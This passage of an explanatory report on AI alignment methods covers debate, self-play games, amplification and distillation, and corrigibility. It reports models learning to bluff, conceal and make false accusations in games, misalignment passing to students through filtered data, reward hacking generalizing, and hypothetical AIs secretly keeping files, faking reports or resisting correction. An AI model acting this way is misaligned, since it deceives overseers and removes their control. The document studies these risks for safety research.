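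Such instructions can change how models talk without changing what they conclude. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 questions about politics and society. Under friendly instructions, models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies, depending on the group. Hostile instructions reduced this to 10–19%. Yet in more than 92% of comparisons, a model's last choice was the same as its first. These questions have no correct answers, so the result doesn't show that a hostile critic would fail to correct a factual error.

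Role-played opposition helped GPT-3.5 with trick questions, probably because it raised answers the model would not otherwise have considered. But it doesn't supply the incentive that safety debate relies on, because a critic that has only been prompted to be hostile is not penalized for missing a fatal flaw.

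## Self-play games that reward winning without checking truth

Self-play games keep the zero-sum rule of safety debate, so they penalize a model for missing an opponent's mistake, but they have no judge to check whether claims are true. A program applies the game's rules and determines the winner. Developers hope that the skills a model learns by trying to win will carry over to mathematics and other reasoning.

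### Three small games in SPIRAL

Liu and colleagues chose TicTacToe, Kuhn poker and a trading game. Kuhn poker uses three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player gets one and the third stays hidden. In the trading game, two players exchange resources, such as wheat and wood, that they value differently.

One model plays both sides, and a prompt tells it which side it is on. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then makes a move. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0. Training then makes the winner's responses, including the reasoning, more likely and the loser's less likely. Throughout training, the model won only 51–52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier.

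Some seats in a game are better than others. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss −1, and the model wins 65% of its TicTacToe games when it moves first and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.3. Liu and colleagues subtract the running average for each game and seat from the result, so a win from this seat counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

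The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 33.4 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7 |
| Self-play, trading game only | 40.0 |
| Self-play, TicTacToe only | 41.3 |
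| Self-play, poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5 |
| Mathematics problems with an answer checker (RLVR) | 46.0 |
| RLVR, then self-play on all three games | 47.9 |

Self-play on poker alone produced most of the gain. Training the model against the fixed opponent raised its win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5% but didn't improve its reasoning scores, which fits Irving's warning about opponents of fixed strength.

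Some of the improvement may have come from learning to give usable answers. Before training, the model did worse than random play at TicTacToe against a Gemini model. Models that already had instruction training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.9 to 25.9, and the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B from 74.1 to 75.9. Liu and colleagues attributed the transfer to habits such as working through cases one by one, which GPT-4.1 found in 72% of poker transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. Similar frequencies in poker and mathematics don't prove that the games caused the habit.

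In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games because hand-written ones are scarce. A second model independently programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two programs disagreed about a result. Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated a larger model playing these games, which raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9. Imitating the larger model on reasoning problems that weren't games gave 60.8, so most of the gain came from imitating the larger model.

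### Adversarial Taboo

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a game played entirely through conversation, in a method known as SPAG. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to make a defender say it by accident, without saying it first. The defender wins by working out the word, but has only one guess. In one game, the word was "momentum", and the attacker asked what property keeps a moving ball going in the same direction. The defender answered "momentum" and lost.

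A program decides the winner by searching the conversation for the word and its grammatical forms, without checking whether anything else the players say is true. The attacker can invent facts, and much of the skill is in hiding the purpose of a question.

The models first imitated GPT-4's games and then went through three rounds of self-play, learning from the winner's moves. LLaMA-2-7B's average over eight benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after self-play. Imitation followed by ordinary instruction training raised it to 51.2, so self-play accounts for about 1.4 points of the gain. A model trained on Twenty Questions, where the players' aims aren't opposed, scored 47.8, below its starting average.

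### Why a good poker player bluffs

The simple game of Kuhn poker shows why zero-sum rewards alone don't produce honesty. Each player puts one chip in the pot and may bet one more. Suppose Alice holds the Queen and declines to bet. Bob has either the King or the Jack, and he always bets with the King. With the Jack, he would lose if they compared cards, but he can bet anyway and hope that Alice folds.

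If Bob never bluffs, his bet always means the King, so Alice folds and he never wins her second chip. Now suppose he bluffs with a fraction b of his Jacks. Folding costs Alice one chip. Calling wins her two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King, so on average it is worth

(2b − 2) / (1 + b)

chips. This equals −1, the value of folding, when b is 1/3. If Bob bluffs less often, Alice should always fold, and more bluffing would then pay. If he bluffs more often, she should always call, and his bluffs would lose money. In equilibrium, he therefore bluffs with exactly one Jack in three.

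A model has to learn to mislead its opponent to play this game perfectly. Bob's bluff isn't a false statement, since he never says what he holds, but other games reward outright lies. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes the card game Bluff, in which players put cards face down and announce what the cards are. The opponent has to guess when to challenge. If they challenge, the program checks the cards, but a lie that nobody challenges still helps the liar.

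A different scoring rule would make honesty the best strategy with the same three cards. Suppose Bob names his card, Alice may dispute his claim, and a dealer then checks the card and moves one chip from whoever was wrong to whoever was right. If Alice disputes every claim, Bob wins a chip by telling the truth and loses one by lying. The game is still zero-sum, but the result now depends on whether Bob's claim is true. Safety debate relies on its judge to determine who is right, as the dealer does here.

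### Honesty after game training

A model could learn to bluff at poker and remain honest everywhere else, so whether bluffing spreads beyond the game has to be tested. He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on three games with secret roles. In one, two of the six players are werewolves who kill villagers at night, and the surviving players vote each day on whom to execute. The model first imitated stronger models' winning turns. It then practised by controlling one player, with frozen copies of itself as teammates and Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team, and its reward depended on which team won.

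The model was also tested outside the games on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to hide bad news. It told outright falsehoods in 62% of conversations before training, 47% after imitation and 31% after reinforcement learning. But during reinforcement learning, concealment and evasive answers rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful conversations stayed at about a quarter.

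The model's deception changed similarly within the games. When it had a secret role, the share of its speeches that accused a player it knew was innocent rose from 22% to 40% during reinforcement learning. Known falsehoods fell from 13% to 7%, excluding one game in which hidden players often copied other players' descriptions. The record of the game can disprove a false statement of fact, but often can't disprove a suspicion. An opponent who exposes only some kinds of deception can push a model towards kinds that are harder to expose, which is also a danger in safety debate.

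These results come from one small model, trained mainly against a fixed opponent. Self-play training collapsed near step 90, when the model began writing until it hit the length limit. Its deceptive skills may also have been specific to Gemma. As the hidden side, it improved from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against a model it hadn't trained with.

Liu and colleagues tested SPIRAL on a game called Truth and Deception, in which one player knows the right answer and tries to mislead the other. The model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. These win rates don't show how much of the gain came from misleading the opponent, or whether the model became less honest elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether their models had learned to cheat or bluff, and urged developers to check. No published experiment appears to have compared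 honesty outside games before and after self-play of the kind used in SPIRAL or SPAG.

Models without such training also deceive when a game encourages it. In *Four Bridges* (2026), every frontier model tested behaved deceptively, at rates from 6% to 100%. The study suggests that models acquire these tendencies in training and may show them wherever similar incentives arise, but it didn't test this.

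### Models that set their own problems

Absolute Zero and R-Zero are also called self-play, but one role sets problems and the other solves them. In one type of Absolute Zero task, the proposer writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program, and the solver predicts the output. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, but it earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. For example, a problem solved once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875.

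These rewards are not constant-sum, because Zhao and colleagues subtract half a point for a wrong answer in the correct format. The solver's average reward is therefore s − 0.5(1 − s) rather than s. For problems that are sometimes solved, adding the other role's reward of 1 − s gives a total of 0.5 + 0.5s, which rises as the solver does better. The training objective also adds the two roles' rewards together, whereas in a zero-sum game one player tries to minimize what the other maximizes.

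Python's checks make the answers reliable but don't cover the rest of what the model writes. Zhao and colleagues reported that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment".

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the program. Their Challenger and Solver start as copies of one model and take turns training. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If a share p of the answers match the key, the Challenger earns

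1 − 2 |p − ½|

according to the formula in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to images. The Solver earns 1 for each match. When p is 0.5, the Challenger gets 1 and the Solver averages 0.5. When p is 1, the Challenger gets nothing and the Solver gets 1. The total falls from 1.5 to 1, so this game isn't zero-sum either.

A majority vote can also reward mistakes. Suppose 30% of the Solver's answers to a question are right and 50% give the same wrong answer. That wrong answer becomes the answer key, the Solver earns its reward by repeating it, and the Challenger gets the maximum reward for the question. Even so, the *R-Zero* project page reports that Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 48.1 after one round of training, but only to 49.1 after three.

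Later systems have used both majority votes and direct checks to judge answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the Challenger for questions on which several versions of the Solver disagree, but still treats the majority answer as correct. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives the solver tasks in a simulated environment and checks whether the solver leaves it in the right final state.

| Method | Opposed rewards? | What decides the reward | Does the reward depend on truth? |
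|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL and SPAG | Yes | The rules of the game | No |
| Absolute Zero | No | Running the code | Yes, for the answer |
| R-Zero | No | A majority vote | Only if the majority is right |
| Safety debate | Yes | A judge | Only if the judge is right |

### Replacing the game result with a judged claim

To turn a system like SPIRAL into safety debate, developers would need to replace the game moves with claims about a question and have a judge decide which side is right. Each player must also be able to recognize the other's false claims. A poker player can't see the opponent's card, but two copies of a model usually know much the same things, so one may know when the other is lying.

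Kenton and colleagues trained a model in this way, as both proposer and critic, with their weaker judge's verdicts as the reward.

Using a judge instead of a game program to decide the winner exposes training to the judge's errors. A TicTacToe program applies fixed rules, so no argument can change the result, but a judge may accept a false claim. If one kind of false claim usually beats the truth, training rewards making it, and because both debaters share weights, both can learn to do so. The process that made SPIRAL's model better at poker would then make this model better at fooling the judge.

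Kenton and colleagues limited critics to 150 words so they couldn't win through length alone, but this also left less room to explain a complicated flaw. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable.

The experiments used mathematics problems because a program could measure how often the judge was wrong. Developers can use the program's verdict as the reward for such problems. They need a judge for questions that no program can check, and its mistakes on those questions are much harder to detect.

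## Whether distillation preserves alignment

In imitative amplification, the model learns to copy a team's answers, so training doesn't reward it for persuading a judge. The method's safety depends instead on whether a model trained to copy an aligned team is itself aligned.

### The argument by induction

Ajeya Cotra explained the plan in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 2018 summary of Christiano's ideas, with the example of a personal assistant. A person trains a first model to do the job as the person would. One copy of the model then finds a time for the weekly meeting, another orders lunch, a third balances the budget, and the person combines their work. This team makes better decisions than the person could alone, and a second model learns to make the same decisions quickly. The person then works with copies of the second model, and the process repeats.

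The case for trusting every model in this series has the form of a proof by induction:

1. The first model is aligned, because it imitates an aligned person.
2. If a model is aligned, a person working with copies of it makes an aligned team.
3. If a team is aligned, a model trained to imitate it is aligned.
4. Alignment therefore passes from each model to the next, however many rounds there are.

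Cotra listed steps 2 and 3 as conditions the method seemed to need, without claiming that they hold. Distillation would have to work "without introducing any misaligned optimization or losing important aspects" of the overseer's values. Cotra therefore recommended narrow training methods such as imitation, which keep a model close to behaviour people already know. A model trained on long-run results has more freedom to discover new strategies, including harmful ones.

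A commenter on the summary accepted the argument for models trained by imitation but not for models trained on rewards. Suppose each team consists of one person and two copies of the latest model, and the first model contributes nothing. After n rounds, the model is imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. A model trained to score highly with such a group might instead find answers the group would never have given. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the team and training the model to maximize it.

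### What fifty rounds do to a small error rate

Suppose each round preserves alignment with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that alignment survives fifty rounds is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. For alignment to have a 99% chance of surviving all fifty, each round would need to preserve it with probability of about 0.9998, which allows about one failure in 5,000 rounds.

The rounds may not be independent. If the main risk is a flaw in the training method, a method that works in the first round may work in all of them, and the overall chance could stay near 0.99. The calculation also treats each round as a complete success or failure, but a model could lose a little alignment in every round without any single change looking alarming.

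In the 2018 experiments, errors built up and reduced accuracy. In one task, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. For 32 shuffles, the hand-written algorithm asked the model where the item would be after 16, and then where an item in that position would be after another 16. The model was always less accurate than the team of algorithm and model it imitated. That team was slightly less accurate than the model had been on problems one level simpler, because it needed several right answers in a row.

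These errors stayed small enough for the models to learn the tasks, and two features of the set-up probably helped. The data, rather than the model, always supplied the correct answer to questions about a single shuffle. When the model's answers contradicted each other, the algorithm returned a question mark instead of a guess. These experiments didn't test alignment, and nobody has a comparable source of correct answers about it.

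### Planned safeguards and their gaps

Christiano expected distillation to be imperfect and proposed ways to limit the damage. One was reliability amplification, which combines several copies of a model so that the group fails less often than each copy. If each copy fails once in 100 tries and the failures are independent, a majority vote of three copies fails about three times in 10,000. But copies of one model tend to fail together, as they do in cooperative debate. Voting is also hard to apply to long outputs such as essays or programs, since no two copies will write the same one.

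In adversarial training, a person or another model searches for inputs that make the new model behave badly, and developers train it to behave well on those inputs. This can only fix the failures the search finds. Suppose a model would leak private data only after receiving a message with a certain digital signature. A searcher who can't forge the signature will never see the leak.

Christiano also wanted the team to oversee distillation as it happens, examining both the new model's answers and how it reaches them. The model may not follow the team's own steps, so the team could detect a bad reason behind a good answer only with a reliable way to read the model's internal workings, and no such method exists yet.

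### Loops in use today

Besides expert iteration, developers now use several loops that turn slower, better work into training data. In one, small models learn from the written reasoning of large ones. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes how DeepSeek did this. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, generated about 800,000 examples, and DeepSeek trained existing models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to reproduce them. R1's training had included a safety reward based on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documented no such training for the small models, so whatever they learned about safety at this stage had to come from the examples.

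In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use this method. The teacher can be a copy of the student that sees extra information, such as a correct solution. That copy is an amplified version of the student, with more information instead of more helpers.

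The closest match to the 2018 loop comes from cooperative debate. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, had several models debate a question until they agreed or ran out of rounds, and then took a majority vote. They trained one of the models with the reward

2 · (matches the group's answer) + 0.5 · (correct format) + 0.5 · e^(−length/120)

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and length is in tokens. The trained model then rejoined the group for the next cycle. If the group is wrong, a well-formatted answer of 120 tokens earns 2.68 for repeating the mistake and 0.68 for being right.

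One cycle of debate and training raised the accuracy of six models on hard school mathematics by 8.9 points on average, and the trained models did slightly better alone than three models did in debate. A second cycle added little, and models with fewer than three billion parameters lost accuracy. Making these smaller models' output less random recovered up to 76% of the loss.

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate for two rounds, then trained the model to prefer the majority's reasoning to the minority's. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's unaided score in competition mathematics rose from 22.9% to 46.0%, with answers limited to 256 tokens. The researchers called the method Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, but by "alignment" they meant agreement among the copies. They cited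 the 2018 safety debate paper as an example of using consensus to improve reliability, although safety debate rewards disagreement.

As in amplification, both methods use a group to produce better answers and train one model to give those answers alone. But the group includes no humans, the reward depends mainly on agreement, and neither training procedure checks whether the model stays aligned.

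### Behaviour, dispositions and unfamiliar inputs

A student model can resemble its teacher in one respect and differ in another. It may copy the teacher's behaviour on the training inputs, refusing the same requests in the same words. It may acquire the teacher's dispositions, such as a tendency to avoid harm. It may also behave as the teacher would on inputs unlike any in training. A student that has memorized refusals in English might comply with the same requests in Welsh.

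The induction needs each model to behave in an aligned way on unfamiliar inputs, because it helps with tasks that were too hard for the one before. Christiano and colleagues noted that the training questions must also cover every subquestion that comes up. Copying behaviour on the training inputs would be enough if designers could guarantee this coverage, but they can't list in advance what a more capable team will ask. They therefore have to hope that the right dispositions carry over to new questions. Those dispositions must also survive the next round of training.

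### Traits that pass through filtered data

A student model can acquire dispositions that nobody can see in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded replies that contained anything else and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before training.

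The same can happen with harmful traits. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on bad medical or sports responses to make them misaligned. Students that started as the original, aligned model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. When the teacher wrote the replies to everyday prompts, a Gemini model removed any harmful ones before the students trained on them. The table shows how often students based on Llama-3.1-8B later gave coherent but misaligned responses. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

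| How the student learned | Everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own text, with the teacher scoring each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Filtering harmful replies out of the student's own text didn't reduce the transfer of misalignment either. Askin and colleagues concluded that the teacher determines which kinds of misalignment a student acquires, and the data determine how much.

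They also cite evidence from production training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that had learned reward hacking in programming tasks became misaligned more broadly. A model trained on the data with the hacking episodes removed was still misaligned.

But subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when those instructions matched the ones in training, but in only 12.9% when there were none (baseline 8.9%). Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their figures may overstate the danger for developers who train all of a model's weights.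 Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose which training method that service uses.

A student may also pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students learned from number lists written by teachers that loved, hated or just thought about the colour crimson. In all three cases, the students' internal representations of unrelated images moved towards crimson by a similar amount. But the students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

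A student model can pick up a trait from a judge that only scores its outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write invented words or lists of numbers, and rewarded them with scores from a copy that preferred a particular animal. The student's preference moved detectably towards that animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, but the shifts were tiny, changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by a few per cent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Amplification doesn't have that protection, because each teacher is built from copies of the student's immediate predecessor.

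Distillation can also transfer a teacher's dispositions along with useful skills. In *Imprinting* (2026), student models improved at exam questions and took on their teacher's tendency to avoid or accept harm. This happened consistently with teachers based on Qwen3-32B but less reliably with Mistral teachers.

This evidence gives the induction some support, since an aligned teacher can pass on more than its training examples show. Askin and colleagues found that aligned teachers restored misaligned students to nearly their original level of alignment, even when the teachers scored the same harmful text that had caused the misalignment. In an amplification loop, however, the misaligned student becomes part of the next teacher.

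### Safety behaviour lost and kept

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same families.

| Measure | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
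| Refusals of questions about events after training, where refusing is right | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Private details revealed after examples that encouraged it | 96.5% | 49.7% |

Distillation roughly preserved one kind of behaviour, improved another and damaged three. Other models trained on reasoning traces, which the study categorised separately, did worse, scoring 41.9% for toxicity and refusing 82.7% of harmless ethics questions. However, the comparison can exaggerate the damage from distillation, because DeepSeek's small models started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been trained for chat. The small models may never have had some of the behaviour they appear to have lost.

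Other studies looked at students that already had safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students became less safe even though they learned from safe responses by OpenAI's o1-mini, which attacks had defeated only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses. But fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training by itself, so the teacher may not be the cause.

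*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) is the most direct test of repeated rounds of distillation. A model repeatedly trained on its own harmless output became less safe, even without a misaligned teacher or harmful examples. The experiment had no person in the loop and wasn't a full test of amplification, but it shows that copying a safe model does not always preserve its safety. One possible reason is that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply, so later training can easily undo it.

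Two students can also look equally safe until training resumes. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a teacher that had learned safety during its initial training. A student that imitated the teacher's text gave in to 0.31% of attacks, but this rose to 15.47% after further fine-tuning. A student that wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's scores started below 3% and rose to only 5.16%. Amplification always continues training after distillation, but a test at the end of distillation would have favoured the first student or found no important difference.

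Distillation can also improve safety when that is its purpose. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a copy of the student with added safety instructions as the teacher. Training all the student's weights on this teacher's scores gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than imitating fixed examples. *EOPSA* (2026) uses a similar method, and its students' safety gains were 137% and 103% of their teachers'. The students that lost safety had mostly been trained for something other than safety, as models in today's reasoning loops are.

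### Checks to add to each round

A developer could start by testing step 2 of the induction, that the amplified system is at least as aligned as the model inside it. The self-distillation study of 2026 measured how often its safety instructions turned an unsafe response into a safe one, and used this rate to choose the instructions. A developer could use the same test to compare a debating group with a single copy of the model. If the group's answers are no safer, there is no reason to expect that distilling them will make the model safer.

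The loop could also keep an aligned model unchanged and use it to repair later ones. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes how to repair a model that gained a skill but lost its safety behaviour. The method uses the damaged model as the teacher for ordinary tasks and the original aligned model as the teacher for harmful prompts. If each round fails 1% of the time, finding and repairing nine in ten failures would raise the chance of remaining aligned after fifty rounds from 61% to 95%.

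After distillation, testers need to check the student's behaviour well outside the training data. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily between topics than between types of task. A student that has learned to give harmful medical advice may therefore give harmful financial advice too, while its summaries look much better. Testers should also vary the opening instructions, which Nief and colleagues found can hide a trait. They should check for traits related to the teacher's, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that students can acquire one of these instead of the same trait. Finally, testers could fine-tune a copy of the student and repeat the tests to see whether its safety would survive further training.

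Checking a distilled student for rare failures takes many tests. To be 95% confident that the student misbehaves on fewer than one input in 5,000, testers would need to see no failures on about 15,000 random inputs. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of inputs they sampled.

Filters can target a trait's internal signal as well as visible content. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a single direction in the teacher's internal activity carries the hidden preference, and students don't acquire it if researchers remove that direction when producing the training data. But the researchers knew which preference they were looking for, and a developer who doesn't know that a teacher has a flaw can't compute the direction to remove.

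Repairing safety may also reduce some capability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compares ways of making DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student safer, measured by the average of its rates of harmful responses and needless refusals. One method using an outside teacher reduced this average to 13.6%, but lowered the reasoning score from 67.7% to 64.5%. Training the student on safety examples it wrote itself kept the reasoning score at 67.6%, but left the average at 19.1%.

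An unchanging aligned teacher also becomes less useful as the loop makes the student more capable. It can still show a much more capable student how to refuse a request for a weapon. But if the student proposes a research plan that the teacher can't follow, the teacher may not be able to tell whether the plan is safe.

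## Human approval and corrigibility in amplification

A student model could help its overseers judge its research plan by explaining it and pointing out where it might go wrong, then leave the decision to them. Christiano wanted every model in an amplification loop to behave like this. He expected the models' values to be slightly wrong, and hoped people could keep finding and correcting the errors with the models' help.

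### What a corrigible system does

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) defines corrigibility broadly. A corrigible system helps its overseers find out whether they built the right system and fix any mistakes. It keeps them informed, helps them work out what they want, and leaves them in effective control. It also tries to ensure that its successors do the same.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigibility more narrowly, as a property of goals. A goal is corrigible if it gives a system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to the goal. Most goals are not corrigible, because a system can usually achieve its current goal better if nobody changes that goal. A model that has only partly learned the intended goal may therefore have a reason to resist the rest of its training.

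Corrigibility differs from both obedience and good values. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to delete some old files. A merely obedient assistant deletes them. A corrigible one first mentions that they are the only copies of the payroll records, and then does what the manager decides. An assistant with good values but no corrigibility might secretly keep the files because it is sure the manager will regret losing them. It may be right about that, but the manager no longer controls the files and doesn't know it.

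Accepting shutdown isn't enough either, because an assistant that always stops when asked could still hide its mistakes so that nobody asks. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, therefore splits corrigibility into several aims in strict order of priority. Deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact all come before task reward, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a lie.

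A corrigible system can still do harm by mistake. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, the researcher Wei Dai imagined a user asking an AI to make some money, and the AI hacking into a bank undetected because it didn't know the user would object. Christiano considered the AI incompetent rather than incorrigible. It would have been incorrigible if it had concealed the hack to avoid being corrected.

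### Judging the action as well as its result

Christiano hoped to get corrigible behaviour through approval-direction. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives his formula, in which the system picks the action that its human operator would rate highest on reflection. A goal-directed system picks the action whose expected results score highest. In chess, it might make a brilliant move that its operator would never have approved, while an approval-directed system plays only moves that look good to the operator.

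The difference matters most when a system could deceive its overseer. An AI that wants its owner's praise can get it by faking a sales report. An approval-directed AI considers what its owner would think now of a plan to fake the report, and the owner would reject that plan. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, compares this to taking pride in being honest. Someone who learned to value honesty from a person they admire could win that person's respect with a lie, but feels ashamed just thinking about doing so.

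The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, but expects its overseer to know for certain. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so the AI takes the detour.

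Byrnes discusses two problems with implementing approval-direction that Abram Demski raised in 2018. People can't rate the billions of plans an AI might consider, so a learned model has to predict their ratings, and its predictions may be wrong. People also can't rate a plan that relies on scientific concepts they have never heard of. Amplification was meant to help by making the overseer more capable along with the model. Byrnes doubts that it would work well, but he has no complete alternative.

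### The basin of attraction

Christiano's argument that small errors would shrink depends on four premises:

1. A system can predict that its overseers want to be able to correct it, even if it is wrong about many of their other preferences.
2. A system that acts on this prediction helps them find its errors, and tries to build successors that share their preferences rather than its own flawed version of them.
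3. These corrections remove errors fast enough to stop them from building up.
4. A person working with copies of such a system forms a team that is also corrigible.

The first premise is plausible for simple cases. A system doesn't need to know much about people to predict that they want it to stop when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. Christiano also argued that recognizing deception is easier than devising it, and that a smarter system should be better at predicting what its overseer would reject.

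He called the result a broad basin of attraction. Suppose each round of amplification and distillation adds one unit of error, and corrections then remove half of the total. Starting from zero, the remaining error rises towards one unit. Without corrections, it would reach 50 units after fifty rounds. But suppose a model with more than five units of error stops cooperating with corrections. Error that starts at two units still falls towards one, but error that starts at six keeps growing.

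If the argument works, developers can tolerate small losses of alignment in any round, as long as they start inside the basin and no single failure is large enough to push the model out of it. The person in each round is there to notice and correct the smaller errors with the model's help. But the 2018 design gave most of that person's decisions to a model trained to imitate the person, and that model can make errors too.

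Christiano acknowledged that some seemingly small changes might push a system out of the basin, and that a model could learn corrigible behaviour that fails on unfamiliar inputs. In a comment on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that corrigibility "has definitely not been pinned down yet" and said he knew of no training method that would ensure it. Armstrong argued that, outside a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out what humans value. A system that can predict how its overseer will react to each true statement can steer the overseer's decision by choosing which ones to make. It is hard to say when this becomes manipulation without some view of what the overseer should want.

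### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged the premise that corrigible systems form a corrigible team. Thousands of well-meaning people could each carry out one small step of a computer program that none of them understands. If the program were designing a weapon, their good intentions wouldn't stop it. Copies of a model that each handle a small part of a problem could be in the same position. If the team as a whole became much smarter than its members and sought their approval, Yudkowsky expected it to manipulate them.

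Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from optimizing for the wrong thing, and hoped to build a team that avoided this both in its members and in the way they worked together. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a team could solve hard problems under that restriction, and Christiano wanted to settle the question with experiments. His 2018 experiments couldn't settle it because they used a hand-written algorithm to split up the tasks.

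Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy. But he argued that perfect imitation requires more ability than doing the task well, just as playing exactly like a great Go master is harder than beating him. An imperfect imitation could pass every test and still do harm that the tests don't cover. For example, a program might solve a Rubik's Cube while secretly using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

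Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He was counting on a smarter overseer to catch such hidden behaviour during distillation, and the overseer would again need a reliable way to read the model's internal workings.

They also disagreed about how a model would learn what people approve of. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that the model might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes some quantity, and then kill its users to maximize it. He also thought a system might seem corrigible while it was weak, then apply the same principle in extreme ways once it became smarter. Christiano replied that corrigibility would be part of how the system reasoned, so the system wouldn't treat it as a separate principle to reinterpret. Neither had a trained system to test this on.

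### Tasks too small for human judgement

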